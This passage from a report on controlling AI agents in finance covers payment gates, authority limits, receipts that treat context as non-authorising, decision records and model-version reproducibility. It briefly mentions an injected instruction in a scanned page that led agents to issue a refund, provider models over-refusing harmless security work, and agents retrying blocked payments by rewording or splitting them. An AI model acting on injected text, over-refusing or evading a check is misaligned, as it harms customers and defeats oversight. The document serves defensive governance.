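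Another test used two payments of 40 units that arrived together, with caps of 70 or 100. Under the lower cap, either payment fits but not both. Across 624 orderings of the checks, commitments and other events, the versions that used current information always admitted the right payments. A version that reused its earlier checks on the cap and reserves went wrong in 188 orderings, and one that reused the whole earlier result went wrong in 362.

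The software under test was a fixed program, so the tests do not measure how reliable language models are. The researchers also wrote the cases, the rules and the reference answers, so the 23 errors in 123 reflect which histories they chose to include, not how often approvals go out of date in a bank. The tests do show that the software follows its rules, and that a system can reach the wrong answer from an assessment that was correct when it was made.

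A correct release can also look wrong later. In 56 of the 624 orderings, the bank ended up above its cap even with the full gate, because the cap fell after the gate had admitted a payment. The gate cannot prevent this, so someone with the authority to do so must decide what to do about the payments already made.

### Why a high score cannot replace a missing condition

Many banks decide whether to act on an alert by adding up signals. Suppose a bank scores each proposal to freeze a customer's account out of 100. It gives up to 30 points for automated flags, 30 for resemblance to known fraud, 20 for the model's confidence and 20 for evidence that the customer made the suspicious payments personally. It freezes the account at 70 or more. A customer whose phone was stolen could score 30, 30, 15 and 0, for a total of 75, and the bank would freeze her account with no evidence that she made the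 payments.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, calls this a compensatory system, because strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. His alternative, Right-to-Act, allows an action only if every required condition holds:

allow the action only if C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 1 and … and Cₙ = 1

Each C is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If evidence about the customer is a required condition, the software responds to the stolen phone by waiting, asking for more information or passing the case to a person, instead of freezing the account. Lavi treats waiting, asking and handing over the case as proper outcomes rather than errors.

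Lavi proves that the scoring system and Right-to-Act are not equivalent. If an action fails one required condition but its other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold, the score allows it and Right-to-Act does not. He adds that no choice of weights can fix this unless the score becomes, in effect, a set of hard conditions.

A bank can easily disguise a requirement as part of a score. If evidence about the customer were worth up to 40 points and everything else up to 60, no account could reach a threshold of 70 without some of that evidence. But weak evidence worth 10 points would be enough if the other signals were at their maximum. With nine equally weighted conditions, the threshold would have to be above 88.9 out of 100 to make each one required, and it would be simpler to list the nine conditions.

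A score can still be used to check a single condition. For the baker's loan, one condition is checked by comparing her score of 9% with the 8% cut-off. An applicant with a risk of 1% passes that test, but her low risk does not allow an underwriter whose authority expired yesterday to approve the loan.

Lavi does not address the difficult decisions of which conditions a bank should require and how to test them. Compulsory conditions can also hold up sound payments. If each of nine conditions wrongly fails for 1% of sound payments, and the errors are independent, the gate holds 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, of the payments it should release. A bank should therefore make a condition compulsory only if it would never waive it in exchange for some other benefit.

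### What an agent can do and what it may do

A gate needs to know which actions an agent is allowed to take. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, at Santander's AI lab, express this with a short formula for what they call bounded decision authority:

EDS = A_F(C_F(D))

*D* is the set of all actions the agent can take. The filter *C_F* removes actions the institution's rules prohibit. The filter *A_F* then removes actions the agent currently has no authority to take, given its role and the risk of the situation. The remaining actions form the effective decision space (EDS), and the agent may take them without asking anyone.

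Suppose the baker's bank lets an agent approve loans of up to £10,000 when the estimated risk is below 2%. The agent's tools would also let it approve a £40,000 loan or refuse an applicant without telling her. The first filter removes the refusal without notice, which British law forbids when software alone makes a significant decision about a person. The second removes the £40,000 loan because it exceeds the bank's limit. An £8,000 loan at 1% risk passes both filters.

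The filter that removes an action determines whether escalating it is useful. The agent can escalate the £40,000 loan to a person with the authority to approve it, but escalating the silent refusal is pointless because nobody at the bank can authorise it.

Under the formula, *D* grows when the bank buys a better model, because the agent can do more, but the EDS stays the same until somebody changes a filter. If the bank withdraws the agent's authority, the EDS shrinks to nothing, although the agent is as capable as before. The Santander researchers would let a violation reduce an agent's authority immediately, but they would require documented human approval to increase it, however good its record. They present all this as a design to test in the field and don't claim that Santander uses it.

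A person's approval of one action should not enlarge the agent's authority either. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a company lets its agent pay approved suppliers within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent proposes a payment of $50,000 to a new supplier, and two authorised people approve it. The payment can go ahead, but the agent's next proposal must still meet the original limits. Without this rule, an agent that often asked for exceptions could end up with a broader mandate than anyone had written.

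### When correct information is not permission

A trading agent reads prices, research, customer messages and earlier conversations, any of which may contain something that sounds like an instruction. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a design, SAGE-Fin, in which this material can support a request but cannot authorise anything.

The software first turns the agent's proposal into a structured request that names the action and the evidence it needs. It then lists any evidence that is missing or out of date, and each gap can reduce what the agent may do. If the agent still has enough authority for the action, a trusted part of the system issues a receipt for that exact message, order or policy. Answering a customer, placing a trade and changing a risk rule each require their own type of receipt, which can't be used for anything else. When the receipt is used, the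 software rebuilds the request from current information and rejects the receipt if a condition attached to it no longer holds.

In the prototype, an agent proposed buying Apple shares because their price had been rising. The system reserved part of the risk budget for the trade, which only holds room under a limit, but refused the order because the evidence was out of date, the agent had promised a profit and some risk controls were missing. The system approved a small purchase of Microsoft shares in normal conditions but refused the same purchase when the market was under stress.

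This would also have stopped the revenue office in the invented example from paying a refund on the strength of a hidden line in a scanned page. Even if the agents had passed the instruction along accurately, it would still have been only text they had read, which doesn't authorize a payment.

The same idea applies to what a system tells customers. SAGE-Fin later ran on the platform of an unnamed digital-asset business, where an earlier system had quoted a customer a fee from the general schedule without checking the account tier on which that customer's fee depended. The schedule was real and the agent had read it correctly, but the platform had no basis for promising that fee to that customer.

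Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases, of which their rules would refuse 587. They compared the full design with simpler checks.

| Check | Approved, of the 587 it should refuse |
|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 294 |
| Receipts checked only when issued | 61 |
| Receipts checked again at use | 0 |

The zero is true by definition, because the full rules determined which cases counted as refusals. The 61 is more useful because it shows what a system misses if it issues receipts carefully but never rechecks them. In eight of the cases, conditions got worse after a valid receipt was issued, and the second check rejected all eight.

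As with the payment gate, the authors wrote both the cases and the rules, so these figures measure whether the software does what they intended. There is some evidence from real use for the part that controls answers to customers. It handled live requests at the platform, and an operations team independent of the developers gave it a strongly positive review, but the platform did not allow the authors to publish any measurements. The parts that control trades and risk rules remain prototypes.

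### The provider's veto and the institution's approval

In all these designs, the institution sets the conditions. Some people would give more of the final say to the company that built the model, which knows the most about how it can fail. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares the two positions.

The argument for the provider is strongest when a model could be dangerous whoever uses it. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can test for dangerous abilities before release, which a bank usually cannot do. The provider can also impose the same safeguards on every customer, including careless ones. Wang accepts that providers should be able to withhold a dangerous model or limit its access to certain tools.

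But the provider doesn't know whether the baker's underwriter has authority up to £50,000, whether the bank has approved a supplier or whether the daily limit has been reached. It also doesn't answer to the baker or the regulator for the result. Wang calls this "authority without consequence" and concludes that the provider should decide which capabilities to release, while the institution decides whether a particular action goes ahead. He finds no public framework in the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan or Canada that gives providers sole authority over such actions, although the EU places the heaviest duties on them.

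Wang scores the two positions on six criteria, and the institution scores higher on five. One of the five is whether the arrangement still works when a company uses software from several vendors. Wang has worked closely on a product meant to solve that problem, and he acknowledges that this may have biased him. The sixth criterion is how early each side can see a dangerous capability, and someone mainly worried about catastrophic misuse would give it much more weight.

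His conclusion holds up better for banks than the scoring does, because the law already makes them responsible for their decisions. It also lets either the provider or the bank block an action. The provider can always do so by having its model refuse, but if the model helps, the bank must still authorise the payment. Refusals can block legitimate work. During Santos-Grueiro's experiments, Anthropic refused many requests to one of its models under a cyber-risk category that also covers harmless security work. A bank whose agent prepares urgent payments needs another way to make them when the model refuses.

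The harder objection is that the provider may know about a hidden flaw that makes the bank's approval a mistake. Wang answers that the provider should disclose it. It should, but the British firms that rely mainly on their vendors' assurances could not tell whether the provider had disclosed everything.

### Delays and wrongly held payments

In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, the check added less than a thousandth of a second on average. Coordination is harder when a bank keeps its approvals in one system and its money in another. The approval system can then issue a pass that works once, for one exact payment, and soon expires. If somebody withdraws the approval after the pass is issued, the payment may still go through before the pass expires. Making passes expire sooner reduces that risk, but more legitimate payments will then fail because they arrive too late.

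A bank could avoid some coordination by dividing the cap. Two agents with 50 units each would never need to check each other's spending. But neither could make the payment of 60 in the earlier example, although 80 of the bank's 100 units were free. Kurz and colleagues mention this kind of division as an alternative, but have not measured the speed of either arrangement.

Wrongly held payments are probably a bigger problem than a delay of milliseconds. A gate that held every payment would prevent all unauthorised ones but would be useless. SAGE-Fin rejects any proposal that it can't turn into a structured request, so a gap in its vocabulary can block a sound trade. The payment gate stops all releases when its recording system fails, which is reasonable for large transfers but harsh on a customer whose rent is due.

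Each held payment therefore needs a named person to deal with it, a deadline and someone to escalate to. In the design by Kurz and colleagues, a case that misses its deadline moves to someone else and the payment stays held, unlike the alert that closes by itself after 48 hours.

### Actions and mistakes that a gate misses

The guarantees in these designs cover only the actions that pass through the gate. Knight Capital's limit failed because its orders did not have to pass through it. A bank has to find every route by which money can leave, including older systems and payments that staff key in by hand, and put the same check on each. Its rules also have to name every fact that matters, because if they leave out sanctions, the gate will release a payment to a sanctioned company.

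A check can also go wrong by combining facts that are each correct but don't belong together. Suppose a credit officer approves a loan based on a company's March accounts, approves it again based on the April accounts, and soon withdraws the second approval. A careless check would release the money because one approval is still in force and the accounts are up to date, even though no current approval is based on the April accounts. Santos-Grueiro's design requires a single complete approval whose parts all belong together.

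The gate can control little after the commitment. The bank cannot recall information it has already sent, and a payment system may fail to confirm whether an instruction arrived. An agent that tries again may word the request differently or split it in two, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes, so the system may not recognise the retry as the same payment. The bank should keep counting the first payment against the cap until it knows what happened to it.

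The gate also does not check whether the mandate itself is correct. Kurz and colleagues tested what happens when a bank's instructions change before they reach the software. In one case, staff can settle a question about a payment of 60 units with a fast check (two units of time and four of effort) or by asking for clarification (six units of time and one of effort). A bank that puts customers first would choose the fast check. If the software receives the priorities in reverse, it asks for clarification, and the customer waits longer.

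Either way, the answer arrives before the commitment, so the payment passes the gate. Reversing the priorities changed the choice in 4 of 32 distinct situations, and the software correctly followed the wrong instruction in all of them. Only someone who compared the instruction with what the bank had authorised would notice the error.

A model can also drift while every action stays within its limits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose vendor upgrades a model that the fund's trading strategy depends on. The strategy starts to behave differently, but no component is faulty and no alert goes off. The configuration condition in the payment gate would catch this if the vendor announced the new version. Otherwise the fund has to watch the pattern of trades, because each individual trade is permitted. Santander's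 example of unequal approval rates also requires watching the pattern, because every individual decision passed its check.

If the baker's bank has set its 8% cut-off too low, it will turn away good customers even if a gate confirms that each refusal has a valid mandate, current evidence and a working record. The credit committee has to find out from the results that the cut-off is too low.

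## What must be recorded, and when does permission lapse?

A refused applicant may complain months after the decision, by which time the underwriter may have moved to another bank and the vendor may have updated the model. The bank then has to show who or what refused the loan, on what grounds and under whose authority. Without this information, the bank cannot give accurate reasons, and the responsible executive cannot show that she took reasonable steps. The bank also needs it to identify which limit or agent was at fault and correct the mistake.

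Lenders already have to answer for past AI decisions. Earnest Operations, a student loan company, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office for $2.5 million in July 2025. The office alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

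### What the record of one refusal contains

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from a decision record and the items it cites. Without the answers, the reader could not explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, repeat it or challenge it. The table applies the questions to the baker's refusal, with some invented details.

| What a later reader needs to know | Entry for the baker |
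|---|---|
| What did the applicant ask for? | A £40,000 business loan, requested on March 2 |
| Why did the case need a decision? | The estimated risk was close to the cut-off |
| What information did the decider have? | The accounts and credit history as they stood on March 4, and the 9% estimate from version 4.2 of the model |
| Who decided, and with what authority? | The underwriter, under a mandate from the credit committee that runs to December 31 |
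| Which rule applied, and how? | Decline applicants above 8%; the underwriter found no reason to escalate |
| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | Refusal of this application; the baker may apply again |
| What does the result not establish? | That the baker would have defaulted |
| What does the result depend on? | The late payments in her credit history being correct |
| Can the bank repeat the decision? | The estimate, yes, from the stored information and version 4.2; the underwriter's judgement, no |
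| How can the applicant challenge it? | Ask for the senior credit officer, who may approve up to £50,000 against a "decline" |

Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome, but less often the step between them. In the baker's case, that step is how the underwriter applied the 8% rule and what entitled her to do so. *Brain API* (2026), a paper on software for controlling AI agents, reports that an auditor could answer two of six questions from a log that held only one proposal and its verdict, and all six from a full decision record. The developers chose the questions and used only ten decisions, so the exact scores mean little, but an auditor still cannot find information in a log if nobody recorded it there.

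The record must also show where the authority came from. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the full chain of delegation and the specific policy clauses in every record. If an agent had refused the baker, its login would identify the program but not the committee that authorized it to make refusals.

The bank must record all this when it makes the decision. Brandes takes this requirement from American administrative law, in which courts judge a government agency by the reasons it relied on when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. If the underwriter writes her reasons only after the baker complains, nobody can tell whether they influenced her decision in March.

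Compulsory boxes on a form do not guarantee a useful record. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check caught all 51 versions with a missing required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were blank. Stricter checks can find blank boxes, but a record with false entries can still pass all of them.

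*AuditWeave* (2026) separates tracing the evidence behind a decision from proving that nobody has altered the record. A digital seal helps prove that the record is unaltered, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was sealed. To find out whether the underwriter read the accounts, the bank needs evidence that she does not control, such as a log from the system that displayed them.

### What the law makes institutions keep

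An institution can comply with the record-keeping rules and still be unable to reconstruct a decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, other recorded information they used, the notice to the applicant and the stated reasons. Lenders must keep these records for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome, or 12 months for most business loans, and longer if they know they are under investigation.

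The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender to keep only the information that staff entered into its software, if the software decides using nothing else. Neither the rule nor the comment mentions the model's version. Twelve months would also be too short to check a model like the baker's, which predicts default over two years.

In the EU, people gained a right to an explanation before institutions had a duty to keep the relevant logs. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026 to decisions based on high-risk AI, including credit scoring. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her can ask the institution what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the EU postponed the logging duties, among others, to December 2027.

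Even then, the Act will set no minimum content for credit-scoring logs. It requires institutions to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. A bank could therefore still have the documentation for a system years after deleting the records of what that system did. Mahale notes that a draft European standard on logging might supply some of the missing detail. Banks also cannot keep everything indefinitely, because the GDPR allows them to hold personal data only for as long as they need it.

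### Authority and the evidence behind it

Han argues that an institution should give AI only as much authority as its retained evidence can justify. He calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap:

Verifiability Gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The verification required rises with the authority that the AI exercised and also depends on the standard of evidence that applies. The verification available depends on whether the institution can reconstruct how the AI reached the result and give whoever is asking a satisfactory explanation of why it acted. The available verification can shrink after the decision if the system changes and the institution has not kept the old version. The gap between required and available verification cannot fall below zero and is measured separately for each decision, so plentiful evidence about one refusal cannot make up for missing evidence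 about another.

Suppose an AI only summarises the baker's file, and the bank keeps the summary. The summary may be enough evidence, because the underwriter still has to give her own reasons. If the bank then lets the same AI refuse applicants but keeps the same kind of records, those records will lack the reasons for a refusal, even though the technology has not changed.

Han also expresses the gap in bits. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways that matter to an auditor, identifying the right one takes three bits, or three yes-or-no answers. A record that holds only one of those answers leaves a gap of two bits. But Han acknowledges that a bank could reduce this figure to zero by storing unrelated data. He does not calculate the gap for any real decision, so the formula is more useful as a principle than as a measurement.

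A bank can close a gap by reducing the AI's authority, keeping better records of each step, or preserving the software so that it can rerun the decision. The bank controls its own limits and records, but it can preserve a vendor's model only with the vendor's permission. Han's four studies therefore focus on rerunning decisions.

### When the vendor or the bank changes the system

For the first study, Han wrote 32 cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. He gave them to four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released over 185 days, and ran each case three times on each version with the same instructions. The second version's usual answers matched the first's in all 32 cases. Agreement later fell to 29 of 32, and every changed answer was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy".

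The new answers may have been better, but a bank that had acted on the old answers could no longer reproduce them. The third and fourth versions also departed from the original answers in different cases, so the bank could not have used the overall agreement rate to identify which past decisions to recheck.

Vendors can also remove the controls that make a model's answers repeatable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Han tested this setting on a small model he ran himself. With the temperature at zero, the model gave the same answer to each case in all five runs. Without the setting, it gave its usual answer in 91% of runs when working alone and in 79% when working as a chain of ten agents.

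In the second study, Han used the same model and cases and changed only the arrangement of the agents. Some gathered facts, others assessed risks or raised objections, and a final agent chose the action. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a chain of ten each made the same decisions on every run, but they agreed with each other in only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that adds a few specialist agents could therefore change whom it lends to without changing its lending policy.

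He then tried up to fifty agents without setting the temperature. The share of runs that gave the usual answer fell to 75% with five agents and rose to 88% with forty. The longer chain was treating different cases alike, so the rise was not an improvement. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that a single agent had cleared.

Even a complete record of such a chain may not show which agent was responsible. Mahale simulated a four-step chain in which one step retrieved information and a later step acted on it. One method identified the last step that could still change the outcome, and another identified the step whose own action made the most difference. The results differed in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers are defensible, so a bank that blames an agent for a wrong refusal has to explain which definition of responsibility it used.

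### Reproducing an old refusal

The same problem can arise without language models or chains of agents. In the third study, Han used FICO's records of applications for home equity lines of credit. He built a simple statistical model from five facts about each of 5,808 applicants, then rebuilt it with 7,745 applicants and no other changes. He tested both versions on 1,937 applications that he hadn't used to build either one.

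The old version of the model scored 0.7901 and the new one 0.7899 on a common measure of how well a model ranks applicants, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A validator would normally see no difference between them, but switching to the new version would have changed the bank's action for 23 applicants.

One of these was the applicant whose score moved by 0.0092. The old version estimated the risk at 0.5580, above the 0.55 threshold for a denial. The new version estimated it at 0.5488, which meant referring the case to a person. Each version repeated its answer in all ten runs, so a test of the current model's stability would not have revealed the problem.

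If the bank keeps only the new version, an auditor who reruns the application will get a referral instead of the original denial, and any explanation from the new version will be for a decision the bank never made. Han used the old version to reproduce the denial, then tested the stated reasons by changing one fact at a time. Each of three changes turned the denial into a referral, as expected if the stated reasons were correct.

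This failure is easy to avoid with a five-input model, which takes up so little space that the bank can keep every version it has used. A bank that rents a large language model usually cannot keep old versions. Han advises such a bank to run a model on its own computers or delegate less.

### A perfect score for approving everyone

The fourth study used 32 of the held-out FICO applications. The old statistical model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. Han gave all 32 to small language models, running each case five times. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2, and its last three columns count the cases by the model's usual answer.

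| Arrangement | Runs that gave the usual answer | Approve | Refer | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, temperature zero | 100% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten agents, temperature zero | 98% | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| One agent, temperature not set | 86% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten agents, temperature not set | 62% | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| Fifty agents, temperature not set | 74% | 0 | 2 | 30 |

With the temperature at zero, the single agent repeated every decision and every word of its reasoning. It also approved every applicant, including the 12 the statistical model had denied. To detect uniform answers like these, Han calculates a score that is 0 when every case gets the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the permitted actions. The score is useful only as a warning, because a system that picked answers at random could also score close to 1.

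Llama 3.2 has only 3 billion parameters and is far weaker than the models a bank would choose today. It also approved everyone before Han added any agents, so the study does not show that long chains cause the problem. A commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, distinguished the invented cases less well in a long chain, but Han tested it in only three arrangements. An ordinary comparison of decisions with repayments would expose a system that approves everyone. But a bank that monitors only repeatability might take a perfect score as a reason to grant the system more authority.

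### Many lenders, two systems

If many lenders rely on one system, a single update could leave all of them unable to repeat old decisions. Han examined 24.4 million mortgage applications that 4,487 American lenders decided in six large states between 2019 and 2023. Federal filings show which automated system, if any, evaluated each application. Automated systems evaluated about 16.6 million of them.

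Two systems handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of these automated evaluations each year. They belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that buy mortgages from lenders. More than a third of the lenders that used automated systems sent over 99% of their cases through one system.

The data show that many lenders depend on the same two systems, but not that this has caused any harm. They do not show when either system changed, whether lenders could rerun an old version, or whether several lenders ever failed an audit for the same reason. Nor do they show that the systems made the final decisions, since lenders can refuse applicants the software recommends. If old versions turn out to be unavailable, better record-keeping at each lender will not recover them. Regulators could solve the problem for thousands of lenders at once by having the two companies preserve old versions.

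### Events that reopen permission

A bank grants a deployment permission based on evidence about a particular combination of system, purpose, actions, limits and people. When part of that combination changes, some of the evidence no longer applies, and the bank has to decide again whether to grant permission.

| Event | What the earlier evidence no longer covers | What to do before restoring full authority |
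|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results, and the ability to repeat past decisions | Store the old version if possible and run past cases through both |
| New data source | The validators' check of the inputs | Check that the data are accurate and that the bank may use them |
| Wider set of actions | The cost of each kind of mistake | Choose new limits and get approval for the new action |
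| Change of reviewers | How many errors the reviewers catch | Test the new reviewers on files with known errors |
| Incident | The belief that the controls work | Find the cause and have an accountable person approve the restart |

A new arrangement of agents should be treated like a new model version, since it changed half the answers in Han's test. A change of reviewers is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. But weak reviewers can add more errors than they remove, so replacing experienced underwriters with trainees could make a useful check harmful.

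Regulators have adopted parts of this list. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, recommends further analysis and a review of controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) goes further in *Guideline E-23* (2025). From May 2027, institutions should update a model's risk rating as appropriate after events such as a drop in performance or a material change in its use, data or infrastructure. The rating determines how senior the model's approver must be, so such an event can move approval to someone more senior.

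Some models change constantly as they learn from new data. OSFI, in a letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, leaves institutions to define when such a model has materially changed. Overall accuracy is a poor test, because in Han's third study it barely moved while 23 decisions changed. A better test would be to run a fixed set of past applications through the model and count how many actions change.

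The set has to be large enough to catch rare changes. In that study, 23 of 1,937 decisions changed (about 1.2%). A random set of 32 cases would miss a change of that size 68% of the time, because 0.988³² is about 0.68. A set of 500 would almost always catch it. The bank could also choose cases close to its cut-offs, since all 23 applicants whose decisions changed started within 0.0161 of one. Running the set every week would help reveal unannounced vendor updates.

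When permission lapses, a system can sometimes stay in use with less authority. The gate that checks payments can block an agent as soon as its version changes, but a bank can let a new credit model keep making recommendations while a person makes every decision. The model regains its authority to refuse applicants after it passes the tests. Without this intermediate step, staff would have a strong reason to call every update minor.

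### Events or fixed dates?

The OCC (2011) told American banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes. The OCC (2025) later clarified that it did not require small community banks to validate their models annually, and SR 26-2 now sets no fixed interval for any bank.

A yearly review alone is too slow for language models. The four Claude versions in Han's study came out about two months apart. At that rate, a bank that always used the newest version would use about six versions between reviews.

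But some changes never produce an event. Applicants gradually come to differ from those in the model's records, reviewers pay less attention, and a system that handled 50 cases a day ends up handling 5,000. Han expects that failures to repeat past decisions will cluster around updates instead of increasing steadily with time. That is plausible, but a model can also become less accurate while its code stays the same, as lenders may have found during the pandemic.

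An expiry date also means that somebody has to renew the permission in their own name. The baker's underwriter loses her authority on December 31 unless the committee extends it, and the bank can treat software the same way. Permission would lapse on the expiry date or after a material event, whichever came first. Nobody has compared these schedules in real institutions, so the bank has to use its own judgement in choosing the interval.

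### Human decisions cannot be replayed either

If authority required exactly repeatable decisions, no person could have it. Six months after deciding on the baker's loan, an underwriter has seen hundreds of other files and may know how the business has done since. Even in the same week, she might have decided differently, as the Chinese loan officers' results on Friday afternoons suggest.

The objection is right about exact repetition. Han's definition allows for this, because the standard that applies to a decision may require an explanation, a reconstruction or both. Brandes lets a record state that a judgement cannot be repeated, arguing that a reader is better off knowing this than assuming there was a calculation.

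The same evidence does not entitle software to the same authority as a human underwriter. An auditor can question the underwriter and give her similar files to judge. She may invent better reasons than the ones she had, but the auditor is still talking to the person who decided. Once a vendor has withdrawn a model, the auditor can test only its replacement.

A mistake in a model update can also affect every branch on the same morning, whereas an underwriter's odd habit affects her own files. If an update changed 1.2% of decisions, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would decide about 1,200 of them differently.

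Banks already limit human authority because they cannot fully check human judgement. They cap amounts, require second signatures and have someone reread a sample of files. A bank that cannot rerun its software can use the same methods. It can also send applications close to the cut-off to a person with authority to approve them.
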